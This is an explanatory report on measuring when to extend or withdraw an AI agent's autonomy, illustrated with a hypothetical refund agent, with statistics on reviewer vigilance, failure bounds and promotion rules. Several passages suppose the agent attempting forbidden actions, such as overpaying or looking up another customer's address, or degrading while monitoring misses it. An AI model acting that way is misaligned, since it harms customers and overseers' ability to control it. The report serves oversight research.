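People supervise agents differently as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions automatically approved every action in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

The same experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops. Anthropic attributes the pattern to a "steady accumulation of trust" and a change in how users supervise the agent. New users approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

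Some evidence suggests that users had good reason to trust the agent more. Between August and December 2025, its success rate on the hardest tasks set by Anthropic's staff doubled, while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But Anthropic acknowledges other explanations for the pattern among users. Manual approval is the default setting, so some people may have changed it to suit a preference they already had. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more intervention. People who disliked the agent may have stopped using it before their 750th session, leaving a more trusting group.

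The rise in interruptions is weak evidence that users are watching for danger. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions). Another 17% of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, a survey of 203 developers. In that survey, 65% gave as a reason for intervening that the agent misunderstood the task or went in the wrong direction, and only 34% cited a risky or destructive command.

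Other findings suggest that approval reflects habit. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 20.6% said they approved by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Salerno and colleagues therefore advise designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference.

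Wu and colleagues found that 64% of developers said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was only slightly lower, at 61%, among those who said they carefully reviewed the agent's code. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve without close review than those who did not (70% against 43%). This difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how long and how often developers had used agents. These are self-reports from an unrepresentative sample, but they give little sign that users match their scrutiny to the risk.

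If users' trust is earned, it should depend on how well the agent performs each kind of work. In the same survey, differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in the autonomy they granted, while differences between activities, such as testing and planning, explained only 2.1%. Most of the remaining variation was unexplained, and some of it may reflect developers adjusting autonomy based on their own experience with particular tasks. A better test would be to make an agent worse in a controlled setting and see whether users check its work more closely.

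The evidence is consistent with people approving proposals out of both trust and habit, but nobody has measured how much each contributes. The refund shop would be wrong to take the fact that staff have stopped reading proposals as a sign that the agent should have more autonomy.

### Ways to improve the evidence

The most direct remedy is to measure sensitivity with seeded errors, which are bad proposals that the operator secretly adds to the reviewers' queue. Anthropic's tester study did a version of this once. The shop could add 100 over a month, with payment disabled for each. If reviewers caught 60, their sensitivity would be about 60%, plus or minus roughly 10 percentage points. Twenty real rejections would then imply between 29 and 40 harmful proposals, before accounting for random variation in the count of 20.

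The result depends on how well the seeded errors represent real ones. Staff can easily write a duplicate claim, but not a kind of fraud they don't know exists. Reviewers may also learn to recognise the fakes, or pay more attention because they know some are present. The extra attention is welcome, but the measured sensitivity then holds only while the seeding continues. Each action class also needs its own seeds, since reviewers may catch nearly all errors in one class and few in another.

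Another remedy is to have reviewers decide a case before they see the agent's proposal, which restores the independence of shadow mode. 凤凰网 reports a similar suggestion from the October trial's researchers, that agents ask for the user's view first. The software should record the reviewer's first decision permanently, because trial participants who had already taken a side often switched after hearing from the agent. This remedy requires a person to do the whole job again, which removes most of the saving from using an agent, but the shop could apply it to a random 5% of requests.

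Operators can also ask for fewer approvals and include more information in each request. Many prompts are hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 incident reports and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. Eighty involved automatic approval, and 31 involved prompts that did not show what the command would do to the user's files. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected line-by-line lists of changes were less likely to approve several kinds of sensitive action without scrutiny.

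Approving several actions together can give the reviewer context that a single action lacks. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside it. A $45 refund, for example, may look reasonable until the reviewer sees that it is the customer's fourth this month. But when one approval covers several actions, a careless approval affects all of them, and the agent may still depart from an approved plan.

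Reducing the number of prompts does not in itself make people more careful. Yan let one group set standing rules to allow, refuse or ask about each kind of action, which cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9. That group blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than the people who were asked to approve every action. Its members had mostly chosen "ask", and then approved two-thirds of the overreach they were asked about.

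A second review helps less than it would if reviewers caught harmful proposals independently. Two independent reviewers who each caught 13.6% would together catch 25.4%, but reviewers tend to notice the same obvious errors. In Anthropic's tester study, the person and the classifier together would have blocked 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. If people had caught 13.6% of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, they would have added about 16.

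A second review also lets the operator estimate the total number of errors, including those both reviewers missed. The operator multiplies the number one reviewer caught by the number the other caught, then divides by the number both caught. In the tester study, people caught 143, the classifier caught 937, and both caught 137, so the estimate is 143 × 937 ÷ 137, or 978. The true number was 1,053. The estimate is too low because the commands that people noticed were also easier for the classifier, and the gap could be far larger for errors that neither is good at recognising. The shop would gain more from a second reviewer who checks different evidence, such as the customer's past claims, than from one who rereads the same proposal.

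## How many successful cases justify letting an agent act?

If an agent handles about 3,000 independent cases without a failure, its operator can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than one case in 1,000. Whether that rate is low enough depends on how much harm a failure would do and how many cases the agent will handle. The operator needs more cases if they resemble one another, or if checks miss some of the failures. Strong evidence from other sources can reduce the number of cases needed.

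### The zero-failure bound

Suppose the refund agent fails each case independently with probability p. Its chance of handling n cases without a failure is then (1 − p)^n. An agent that fails 1% of the time has a 0.99^300, or 4.9%, chance of handling 300 cases without a failure. A run of 300 cases without a failure is therefore good evidence that the agent's failure rate is below 1%, because an agent with a higher rate would have less than a 4.9% chance of completing one.

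The 95% upper limit is the failure rate at which the chance of such luck is exactly 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n, this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Independent cases | Upper limit with no failures | Upper limit with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.99% | 1.57% |
| 3,000 | 0.100% | 0.158% |
| 30,000 | 0.0100% | 0.0158% |

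One failure raises the limit by more than half, so the shop would need about 4,740 cases instead of 3,000 to show a failure rate below 0.1%.

Taneja and Weber (2026), in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, apply this bound to agents that run commands on a computer. They criticise the rule that ten clean approvals are enough to let an agent act alone, since ten clean cases cannot rule out a failure rate as high as 25.9%. They put the chance that the next action fails lower, at about 8% under one common assumption. An operator needs 59 clean cases to rule out a failure rate above 5%, and 598 to rule out one above 0.5%. For 13 of their 33 action classes, including reading credentials and running destructive commands, they argue that no number of clean cases is enough to let an agent act alone. Taneja and Weber sell a product that controls agents' permissions, but anyone can check their arithmetic.

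The bound covers only failures that somebody would have noticed. If the shop counts every approved proposal as a success, and its reviewers catch failures only as often as Anthropic's testers did, 3,000 consecutive approvals limit the true failure rate to about 0.73%, not 0.1%. Taneja and Weber describe the same weakness in their own method, in which the operator counts successes achieved under review and then removes the reviewer.

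### From a failure rate to monthly harm

The shop at first lets the agent pay up to 100 refunds a day, or about 3,000 a month, of up to $50 each. After 3,000 clean cases, the upper limit on the error rate is 0.1%, or about three bad refunds a month on average, costing up to $150. After only 300 clean cases, the limit is 1%, or about 30 bad refunds a month, costing up to $1,500.

The grant's limits cap the loss at $150,000 in a 30-day month, even if the agent suddenly starts paying every fraudulent claim. That is far more than the $150 estimate, which holds only if next month's cases resemble those in the test. A shop that could absorb a loss of $150 but not $150,000 is relying heavily on its evidence, and would do better to start with a smaller daily allowance, such as 20 refunds, which would cap the monthly loss at $30,000.

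The shop can also work backwards from a loss it would accept:

n ≈ 3 × V × L ÷ B

- n is the number of clean cases needed.
- V is the number of cases the agent will handle each month.
- L is the loss from one failure.
- B is the average monthly loss the shop will accept.

For lost parcels, a budget of $150 a month requires 3 × 3,000 × 50 ÷ 150, or 3,000 clean cases. For faulty goods, with 1,000 requests a month and up to $500 at stake in each, the same budget requires 10,000 clean cases, which would take the shop ten months to receive. The shop could instead keep people in charge of those requests, or accept an average loss of $1,500 a month, which requires only 1,000 clean cases.

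The budget is an average, so individual months will vary. An agent with a 0.1% failure rate has a 95% chance of paying at least one bad refund in a month of 3,000 cases, and about an 8% chance of paying six or more. The calculation also leaves out wrong refusals, whose cost the shop would have to estimate separately.

### Correlated cases

When a courier loses a van-load of parcels, 30 customers may send the shop nearly identical requests on the same day. An agent that handles one of them correctly will probably handle the rest correctly too, so the 30 cases provide less evidence than 30 unrelated ones. A standard formula estimates how many independent cases they are worth:

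effective sample = n ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

- n is the total number of cases.
- m is the number of cases in each group.
- ρ is the correlation within a group. It is 0 if cases in the same group are no more alike than any others, and 1 if they always have the same result.

With 3,000 cases in groups of 30 and a correlation of 0.1, the effective sample is 3,000 ÷ 3.9, or about 770. This raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 0.1% to 0.39%, and the highest average monthly loss consistent with it from $150 to nearly $600. If every group succeeded or failed as a whole, the shop would have only 100 independent cases and an upper limit of about 3%. The formula comes from work on the precision of averages, so it is only a rough guide for very rare failures.

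A run without failures can't be used to measure the correlation, because there are no failures to compare. The shop could check whether the agent's mistakes in shadow mode came in clusters, or it could cautiously count each group as one case. *AgentS4D* (2026), a benchmark of the risks agents pose while they work, accounts for the correlation by randomly resampling its 76 source tasks, keeping all the test cases derived from each task together. It recalculates the results 5,000 times to see how much they vary. This method works only if some cases failed, because otherwise no sample will contain a failure.

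Copies of an agent tend to fail on the same tasks, so running several adds less evidence than independent tests would. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026), two agents worked in sequence on 18,000 tasks. When they used the same model, both failed on 90% of the tasks where at least one did. Joint failure was less common when they used different models. The shop therefore shouldn't count a second copy's success on the same request as another clean case, or assume that a checker built on the same model will catch the agent's mistakes.

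### Predicting the next period

A 95% upper limit on the failure rate means that an agent failing at or above that rate would have had at most a 5% chance of such a clean run. People often misread it as a 95% chance that the true rate is below the limit. To say how likely the agent is to keep succeeding, an operator needs Bayesian inference, which starts with a prior (beliefs held before the test) and updates it using the results.

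The simplest choice is a uniform prior, which treats every failure rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After n clean cases, the chance that the next m will also be clean is then:

(n + 1) ÷ (n + m + 1)

After 3,000 clean cases, the shop can be 95% sure that the agent will handle the next 157 without a failure, 91% sure of the next 300, and only 50% sure of the next 3,000. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) derives the same even chance for software that runs continuously. If an observer has no other evidence, the software must run for a billion hours without failure before the observer can give it an even chance of running for another billion without failure.

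A uniform prior is too pessimistic for most agents. It implies an average failure rate of 50% before the test starts, and no sensible organization would test an agent it expected to fail half the time. But any other prior needs a justification, and the choice strongly affects the estimated failure rate when the test produces no failures.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Researchers at City, University of London and elsewhere have developed conservative Bayesian inference, which requires the operator to state only a partial belief, such as "I am 90% confident that the failure rate is at most 0.01%". The method then uses whichever prior consistent with that belief gives the most pessimistic answer.

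Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, proved what the worst prior looks like. Suppose the refund shop holds the 90% belief above and wants to claim, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is at most 0.1%. If the test produces no failures, the worst prior places 90% of the probability at a rate of exactly 0.01% and the other 10% just above 0.1%. An agent at the lower rate has a 92% chance of handling 830 cases cleanly, and an agent at the higher rate has a 44% chance. After 830 clean cases, the probability that the agent has the lower rate is:

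(0.90 × 0.92) ÷ (0.90 × 0.92 + 0.10 × 0.44) = 0.95

The number of cases depends strongly on the belief the shop starts with.

| Prior confidence that the rate is at most 0.01% | Clean cases needed to claim at most 0.1% |
|---|---|
| 90% | 830 |
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 10% | 5,710 |

The zero-failure bound requires about 3,000 cases for the same claim. A strong prior greatly reduces the testing needed, and a weak one increases it. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for self-driving cars, where a strong prior reduced a RAND estimate of 275 million fatality-free miles to 69 million and a weak one raised it to 476 million. The prior belief must rest on evidence other than the test cases, or the operator will count the same successes twice.

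Under this method, a single failure raises the number of cases needed by the shop with 90% prior confidence from 830 to about 7,660, assuming that no agent could fail less than once in a million cases. The failure is much more likely to come from an agent with a 0.1% failure rate than from a nearly perfect one, so it weakens the confidence that had let the shop test fewer cases.

The method cannot support a claim stronger than the original belief. A shop that starts with confidence in a 0.01% rate can never use the method to claim 0.001%, however many clean cases it collects. The record also needs to show the type of each failure. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows that an assessor who knows how many failures occurred, but not their types, can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when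 trying to be cautious. This gives the refund shop another reason to count wrong payments and wrong refusals separately.

### Extending confidence in stages

Staged autonomy requires only enough confidence in an agent to cover the next stage, not proof that it will be safe forever. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes aircraft certification in a similar way. Although flight tests cannot show that an aircraft type will be safe over its whole working life, they might justify six months of operation with a small fleet. Six months without a failure then helps to justify the next six, with more aircraft.

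In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) use a system's record of safe operation to calculate a "confidence horizon", the amount of future operation for which the chance of a mishap stays acceptably low. They start with the operator's confidence that the system has no fault that could cause a mishap, and assume the worst about everything else. The horizon is a multiple of past operation, so each period without a mishap extends it. The table applies their figures to an agent that has handled 3,000 cases without a mishap.

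| Prior confidence that the agent has no such fault | Further cases covered, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 7.1% | 120 |
| 50% | 600 |
| 82% | 3,000 |
| 92% | 15,000 |

With 50% prior confidence, the shop could allow 600 more cases, or six days at 100 a day. If those went well, it would have 3,600 clean cases and could allow another 720. The horizon is a number of cases, so the shop uses it up faster if it raises the daily limit. Bishop and colleagues describe a vehicle fleet whose horizon is five times its past operation. One clean year supports five more if the fleet stays the same size, but only about another year and a half if the fleet grows steadily from nothing, because more vehicles are on the road.

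These results no longer hold after a single mishap. They assume that the system and its use stay the same, that future cases come from the same mix as past ones, and that mishaps occur independently. The operator must also have some reason to believe that the system has no dangerous fault. Bishop and colleagues consider that plausible for simple safety mechanisms but not for complex systems based on machine learning. For those, the operator can instead claim that the failure rate is too low to matter over the period in question, which limits how far ahead the method can be used to predict.

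The method therefore fits the refund agent's ordinary misjudgements poorly, because a language model that reads thousands of customers' stories will get some wrong. It is better suited to a narrower claim, such as that the agent and the payment system together will never refund the same order twice. For routine errors, the shop can accept some failures and estimate their rate.

### The limits of testing

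Some failures are so harmful that an operator needs them to be extremely rare. To show that an agent makes such an error less than once in a million cases, the shop would need about 3 million cases without one, which would take 25 years to collect.

Littlewood and Strigini argued in 1993 that testing alone cannot show that the most critical software meets its required failure rate, such as fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours in civil aircraft. Even a Bayesian observer would need to believe the software was nearly that safe before testing began. That same year, Butler and Finelli calculated the testing time in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. For a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, the average wait for a failure is about 1.1 million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce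 the wait to 114 years.

Butler and Finelli also considered whether engineers could fix faults as they found them and extrapolate the improvement. Each remaining fault takes longer to appear than the one before. For six experimental programs, they estimated that finding the last fault that needed fixing would alone take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

They allowed one exception, for slow systems that engineers can test quickly. A system that receives one input a day but takes a tenth of a second to test could reach the same standard in 1.3 years. This exception doesn't fully cover AI agents. A shop can replay a month of requests in a few hours, but replaying them again doesn't add new ones, and invented requests are not a full substitute. Someone also has to decide whether each answer was right, which Butler and Finelli note can take much longer than running the test.

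Littlewood and Strigini reviewed other kinds of evidence that an operator could add:

- **Experience with similar systems.** If nine earlier agents built in the same way all met their targets, a simple Bayesian estimate gives the tenth a 10 ÷ 11, or 91%, chance of doing so. This assumes that the new agent really is similar, which is hard to measure for software.
- **Mathematical proof.** A proof can rule out certain errors, but it applies to a formal description of the system, which may differ from the real one.
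- **Small changes to a trusted design.** This works best if the parts interact in simple ways, because a repair in one place can cause a fault elsewhere.
- **Separate safety functions.** Engineers can put critical checks in a small, simple component, which is easier to verify than the whole system.

They concluded that combining such evidence would help only modestly, and that it was often better to design the surrounding system so that it doesn't depend on extremely reliable software. British nuclear guidelines at the time never assumed safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. For the refund agent, this is another reason to enforce the most important limits in the payment system, where engineers can check a rule far more easily than they can check a language model's judgement.

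Simple safeguards also reduce the risk that comes from doubt about a system's failure rate. Strigini (2025) gives the example of an assessor who is 90% sure that a system fails once in 10 million missions but allows a 10% chance that it fails once in 100. The overall risk of failure per mission is about one in 1,000, almost all of it from the 10% doubt. Strigini suggests justifying a backup claim, such as that the rate is at most one in 10,000 even if the main claim is wrong. That would reduce the overall risk to about one in 100,000.

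### Repeated looks at the data

The zero-failure bound assumes that the operator chooses the number of cases in advance and tests once. In practice, people often watch a dashboard and expand the agent's permissions once the numbers look good, which gives an unreliable agent many opportunities to pass by chance.

Taneja and Weber's own rule has this weakness. It requires 59 clean approvals in a row to show a failure rate below 5%, and the count returns to zero after each rejection. An agent with a 5% failure rate has only a 4.8% chance of passing on its first 59 cases. But it can keep trying, and Taneja and Weber calculate that it will pass after an average of 392 cases. They present this as a drawback of the rule, but it also means that an agent that isn't good enough will eventually pass. By the same formula, an agent that fails 10% of the time passes after about 5,000 cases on average,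 or two weeks of the shop's requests.

Sequential tests avoid this problem by setting a stricter standard that remains valid however often the operator checks. Suppose the shop wants to reject any agent that fails on 0.1% of cases or more, and hopes that its own agent fails on only 0.01%. It starts with a score of 1 and updates it after each case:

- After a success, it multiplies the score by 0.9999 ÷ 0.999, or about 1.0009.
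- After a failure, it multiplies the score by 0.0001 ÷ 0.001, or 0.1.

The agent passes if its score reaches 20. Each multiplier compares how likely the result would be for a good agent and for a bad one. If the agent's true failure rate is 0.1% or higher, the score does not grow on average, and its chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) applies scores with this property, called "e-processes", to audits in which the auditor chooses each test after seeing earlier results.

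The refund agent would pass after 3,327 cases without a failure, about 11% more than the fixed test requires. That small increase lets evaluators check the results after every case. One failure would add about 2,560 cases to the total.

Bhardwaj and colleagues point out that this kind of test doesn't require independent cases. It assumes that a bad agent has at least a 0.1% chance of failing on every case, given the results of earlier cases. Clustered failures therefore remain a problem, because an agent that is almost perfect on most days but fails badly on one day a year could still pass.

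Sequential tests can also save time when engineers compare software versions. *AgentAssay* (2026) uses the statistician Abraham Wald's sequential test, which has separate thresholds for passing and failing, to check whether a new version of an agent has become worse. In its example, the test checks whether an agent still succeeds on 90% of tasks or has dropped to 80%. If the rate is still 90%, the test takes about 52 trials on average, roughly half as many as a test of fixed size. Similar tests suit canary releases, in which engineers watch errors continuously and want to withdraw a faulty version quickly. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) notes that no one had yet used such methods to judge whether there is enough evidence for governance decisions about AI.

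### Choosing the best of many candidates

Testing many agents also increases the chance of a lucky result. Suppose the shop tries 20 versions of its agent on 300 separate cases each, and every version fails 1% of the time. Each version has a 4.9% chance of a perfect score, so the chance that at least one gets it is about 63%. If the shop picks that version and reports only its result, it will look better than the others even though it isn't. Traders run into the same problem when they test many strategies on past prices and choose the best one.

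The simplest solution is to test the chosen version again on new cases and ignore its earlier score. Alternatively, the shop can divide the 5% risk of error among the 20 candidates, which raises the number of clean cases each one needs from 299 to 597.

A similar problem arises when an operator tests many action classes. If 100 classes all fell just short of the required reliability, about five would still pass a 95% test by luck, a limitation Taneja and Weber acknowledge in their own method. The operator can require stronger evidence for every class, or apply the stricter tests mainly to classes where a mistaken promotion would do the most harm.

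## Which measurements should open and close each stage?

Each move up the ladder removes a safeguard, so the shop should first measure how well it and the agent will manage without that safeguard. Propose-only operation exposes reviewers to the agent's mistakes. Before starting it, the shop should check that the shadow run covered the work and that the agent rarely tried anything forbidden. A bounded grant removes prior approval, so the shop needs to know how much harm the agent's errors would do and whether the agent refers doubtful cases to staff. A wider grant raises the possible loss from a fault, so the shop needs to be able to find errors quickly and reverse them. Demotion should require less evidence than promotion, because returning work to staff usually does less harm than letting a fault continue.

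### The problem with average accuracy

Accuracy counts every error equally. Suppose agent A gets 20 of every 1,000 refunds wrong, by $5 each time, while agent B gets five wrong, each time by paying a false $450 claim. Agent B is more accurate (99.5% versus 98%), but its errors lose the shop $2,250, compared with $100 for agent A.

Severity weighting corrects for this by multiplying each error by the harm it does. It works well for financial losses but poorly for harms that are hard to price, such as exposing customers' home addresses. For those, the shop needs a separate limit that good results elsewhere cannot offset.

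An average over single attempts also hides inconsistency. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), a Google study, tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. The questions form 136 groups of four variants, which differ in details such as names or layout but require the same skill. Each model tried every question six times. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. They averaged 86% when all 16 answers had to be correct, from four tries at each of the four variants.

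If a model gets c of n tries right, the chance that k tries drawn at random from them are all correct is:

(c ÷ n) × ((c − 1) ÷ (n − 1)) × … × ((c − k + 1) ÷ (n − k + 1))

A model that answers a question correctly on five of six tries scores 83% on a single try, but only 33% when four tries must all be correct. Small differences in accuracy can become large differences in consistency. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on single tries and 29.4 points on the 16-answer test.

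Some of this drop occurs simply because 16 answers give a model more chances to fail than one. On average, about half of the drop came from questions that a model always got wrong, and half from questions that it got right only some of the time. Repeating a request reveals unstable decisions, and rewording it can reveal wordings that the model consistently gets wrong. Among the 12 best models, most groups with any failures had them on only one of the four variants, so success with one wording doesn't guarantee success with another.

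Inconsistency matters to the refund shop because customers can ask again. If the agent pays a particular false claim on one try in six, a fraudster who submits it four times has a 52% chance of getting the money.

The 86% figure doesn't estimate how reliably an agent handles refunds, because Kelly and colleagues chose questions that had already caused some model to fail, and the models had no tools. Mistakes in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers, and these are more relevant to photographs of damaged goods than to courier records. People answered 91% of the original questions correctly but didn't take the 16-answer test. The shop should check how consistent its own staff are before it demands perfect consistency from the agent.

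### From shadow mode to propose-only operation

Coverage matters more than accuracy at this gate because reviewers will still check every proposal. The shop can tolerate more errors than it could from an agent acting alone, but it needs to have seen the agent handle each type of request that the agent will make proposals for. It can set a minimum number of shadow cases for each action class and for each subgroup, such as a courier or language.

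The agreement rate mainly indicates whether the agent will save any work. In the shop's shadow run, the agent and staff agreed on only 60% of expensive faulty goods. If reviewers had to correct the other 40%, they might finish sooner without the agent.

An agent's attempts at forbidden actions, such as paying $700 or looking up another customer's address, matter even when software blocks them, because the block could fail. If the agent makes five attempts in 10,000 requests and the block fails once in 1,000 attempts, one attempt succeeds in every 2 million requests on average. If the agent makes 500 attempts in 10,000 requests, one succeeds in every 20,000 requests on average, or about once every two months.

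That calculation assumes that the block fails at random, but a fraudster who finds a gap will keep using it. The shop should therefore also test the agent with hostile requests, such as requests to leak data, and set a stricter standard for them. *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*, a design from Amazon's cloud computing business, includes such tests for each new version of an agent. A single unauthorized tool call in any of them blocks the release. For ordinary requests, the shop could allow a few unauthorized attempts as long as its engineers can explain each one.

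### From propose-only operation to a bounded grant

Before removing prior approval, the shop should estimate what the agent's errors would have cost if nobody had stopped them. It needs to correct for the errors that reviewers missed, and to do so separately for each kind of error:

expected loss = Σⱼ (rⱼ ÷ sⱼ) × Lⱼ

- rⱼ is the number of proposals that reviewers rejected for error type j.
- sⱼ is the reviewers' sensitivity to that type of error.
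- Lⱼ is the average loss from one such error.

The table shows hypothetical results for 3,000 proposed refunds for lost parcels.

| Type of error | Rejected | Reviewer sensitivity | Estimated errors | Loss per error | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong amount | 24 | 80% | 30 | $4 | $120 |
| Duplicate refund | 3 | 60% | 5 | $40 | $200 |
| False claim | 1 | 10% | 10 | $45 | $450 |
| Total | 28 | | 45 | | $770 |

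Reviewers rejected only 0.9% of the proposals, but the expected loss is more than five times the shop's monthly budget of $150. Wrong amounts account for most of the rejections but only 16% of the loss. The estimate for false claims is very uncertain because it depends on a single rejection. The true number of false claims could plausibly be as high as 56, which would cost about $2,500. The shop should use that estimate when it decides whether to let the agent act.

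The agent also needs to refer doubtful cases to staff, because nobody else will see them before it acts. Suppose it would get 20 of 1,000 requests wrong, and it refers 100 to staff. If those 100 include 16 of the 20 errors, it will get only four of the remaining 900 wrong, or 0.4%. A random 100 would include about two of the errors and leave 18, or 2%. The shop should measure both the share of errors the agent refers and the share of all requests it refers, because an agent that refers everything catches every error but saves no work.

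Propose-only operation is a good time to measure this. The agent can mark the cases it would have referred, and the software can hide those marks so that reviewers don't check the unmarked cases less carefully.

An agent's expressions of doubt may be a poor guide. Kelly and colleagues used an AI judge to examine failed questions and found that Anthropic's models had hedged on 39% of theirs, Google's on 14% and OpenAI's on 7%. The models declined to give a definite answer in only 4% of wrong attempts. They had not been told to refer difficult questions to a person, so a well-designed agent might do better. The shop can also have software refer requests based on facts, such as a customer's third claim in a month or a courier record that contradicts the customer's story.

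### From a bounded grant to a wider one

Once the agent acts alone, the shop can judge it by real outcomes, but some problems take time to appear. If customers' banks can take 60 days to report disputed payments, last month's refunds may look better than they are. The gate measurement should include only refunds old enough for most problems to have appeared. The shop also needs to audit a random sample of refunds, because a customer who receives money by mistake is unlikely to complain.

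The longer the shop takes to detect a fault, the more money it can lose. The first grant allows refunds of up to $5,000 a day. If the agent starts paying every false claim and nobody notices for 30 days, the shop could lose $150,000. If the shop stops the agent within two days, it can lose at most $10,000. Cutting that time to one day would let the shop double the daily limit without increasing the maximum loss.

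The shop can measure detection time with drills, in which someone secretly introduces a harmless fault and records how long staff take to stop the agent. AWS suggests a continuous version, which adds artificial cases to live traffic and checks which tools the agent uses and in what order. Ten such cases a day would give the shop a 65% chance of catching a fault within a day if it affects one case in ten, but only about a 10% chance if it affects one in 100.

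The shop also has to show that it can stop the agent and undo its actions. The World Economic Forum recommends testing the ability to pause an agent, revoke its access and restore earlier conditions before it goes live. AWS records conditions before each action so that operators can recover from mistakes. Such a record lets the shop restore a changed address, but it won't bring back a refund that a fraudster has already spent. The shop should try to recover real mistaken payments and record what share it gets back. If it usually recovers 40%, the $10,000 maximum loss becomes an expected loss of about $6,000 in the same scenario.

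### The Digital Apprentice rule

Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, propose an explicit rule for promoting and demoting agents. Under their rule, an agent earns permission separately for each skill. It starts by observing, then drafts outputs in isolation, then produces outputs that a person must approve, and finally acts on its own under monitoring. Moving from observation to drafting requires only human authorization. The later promotions use the correction rate, the share of outputs that a person had to correct:

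ρ(W) = corrected outputs in W ÷ all outputs in W

W is a window, a fixed number of consecutive outputs for one skill. The agent must meet these conditions:

- The correction rate is lower than it was three windows earlier.
- The correction rate is no higher than a set ceiling.
- If a validated quality scorer is available, a required share of outputs scores above a set threshold.
- A person has explicitly authorized the promotion.

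Suppose the shop uses windows of 500 proposals and a 4% ceiling on the correction rate. Reviewers correct 30 proposals in the first window, then 25, 22 and 15. The correction rate has fallen for three consecutive windows, from 6% to 3%, so the agent meets the correction conditions. Suppose the shop also requires 95% of outputs to reach a quality score of 0.8. If 480 of the latest 500 do, or 96%, the agent meets the quality condition too. The refunds manager can then authorize the promotion.

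The software automatically demotes the agent if the correction rate rises above a separate limit or if the agent's uncertainty about unfamiliar inputs becomes too high. To regain its permission, the agent must meet all the promotion conditions again, and a human must reauthorize it.

If the shop requires improvement, an agent that never needs corrections can't pass, because its correction rate can't fall below zero. An agent whose true correction rate stays at 3% will also appear to improve by chance, with a lower rate in its latest window of 500 than in the one three windows earlier about 46% of the time. The ceiling does more to exclude bad agents, and the shop could drop the improvement condition for an agent that already performs well.

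Tired reviewers can also make a bad agent seem to improve. If the shop's reviewers lost vigilance as sharply as Anthropic's testers did over a session, the correction rate for serious errors would fall by about 70% without any change in the agent. Weber and Taneja recognize the problem and recommend seeded errors, but their promotion formula has no term for reviewer sensitivity. Their demotion rule may fail for the same reason. Once the agent acts alone, people correct only the exceptions they notice, so the correction rate could stay low as the agent gets worse.

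Weber and Taneja's small pilot tested the quality of outputs. In each condition, one language model answered 40 to 60 prompts and another graded the answers on six qualities. The average score rose from 0.717 to 0.957 after the researchers gave the system structured guidance on an expert's methods. On a new topic, the average fell only to 0.930, even though the score for giving a clear next step was just 0.770. Changing how the system produced answers restored the average to 0.957. No agent in the pilot gained permission to act, so the results don't show whether agents that pass the rule cause fewer incidents. Weber and Taneja leave the promotion and demotion thresholds to the operator, except for the three-window comparison.

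### Other published frameworks

AWS's design gives each agent a score from 0 to 100 over its last 50 actions, combining accuracy (25%), safety (20%), consistency (20%), compliance (20%) and efficiency (15%). Agents scoring up to 40 can only read and list data. From 41 to 70, they can make changes, with human approval for high-risk ones. From 71 to 90, they act more freely, with anomalies flagged for review. Above 90, they have full access and people check their work only afterwards. To enter a tier, an agent must stay at least five points above the tier's minimum for a full 50-action window. It loses the tier as soon as its score falls below the minimum. The five-point gap prevents an agent near a boundary from repeatedly gaining and losing permissions.

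By these weights, an agent with a zero on safety and perfect scores on everything else would still total 80, enough for the third tier. AWS prevents this with a separate safety floor, but does not give its value. AWS also caps the safety score according to how often operators reject the agent's proposals, so a 30% rejection rate limits it to 70. An agent with that safety score, an accuracy score of 70, and perfect scores on everything else would total 86.5, and could qualify for the third tier unless the safety floor were higher than 70.

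The score applies to the whole agent, so success with small refunds could help it gain permission for large ones. The window is also short, and even 50 actions without an error cannot rule out a failure rate of nearly 6%.

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) argues against relying on a single trust score and instead treats permission as a set of separate limits on matters such as actions, value, approval and time. Under this proposal, evidence supports a permission only while the evidence is valid and applies to current conditions. Good results from practice trades, for example, may show that an agent obeys limits, but not how it would cope with losses in a real market.

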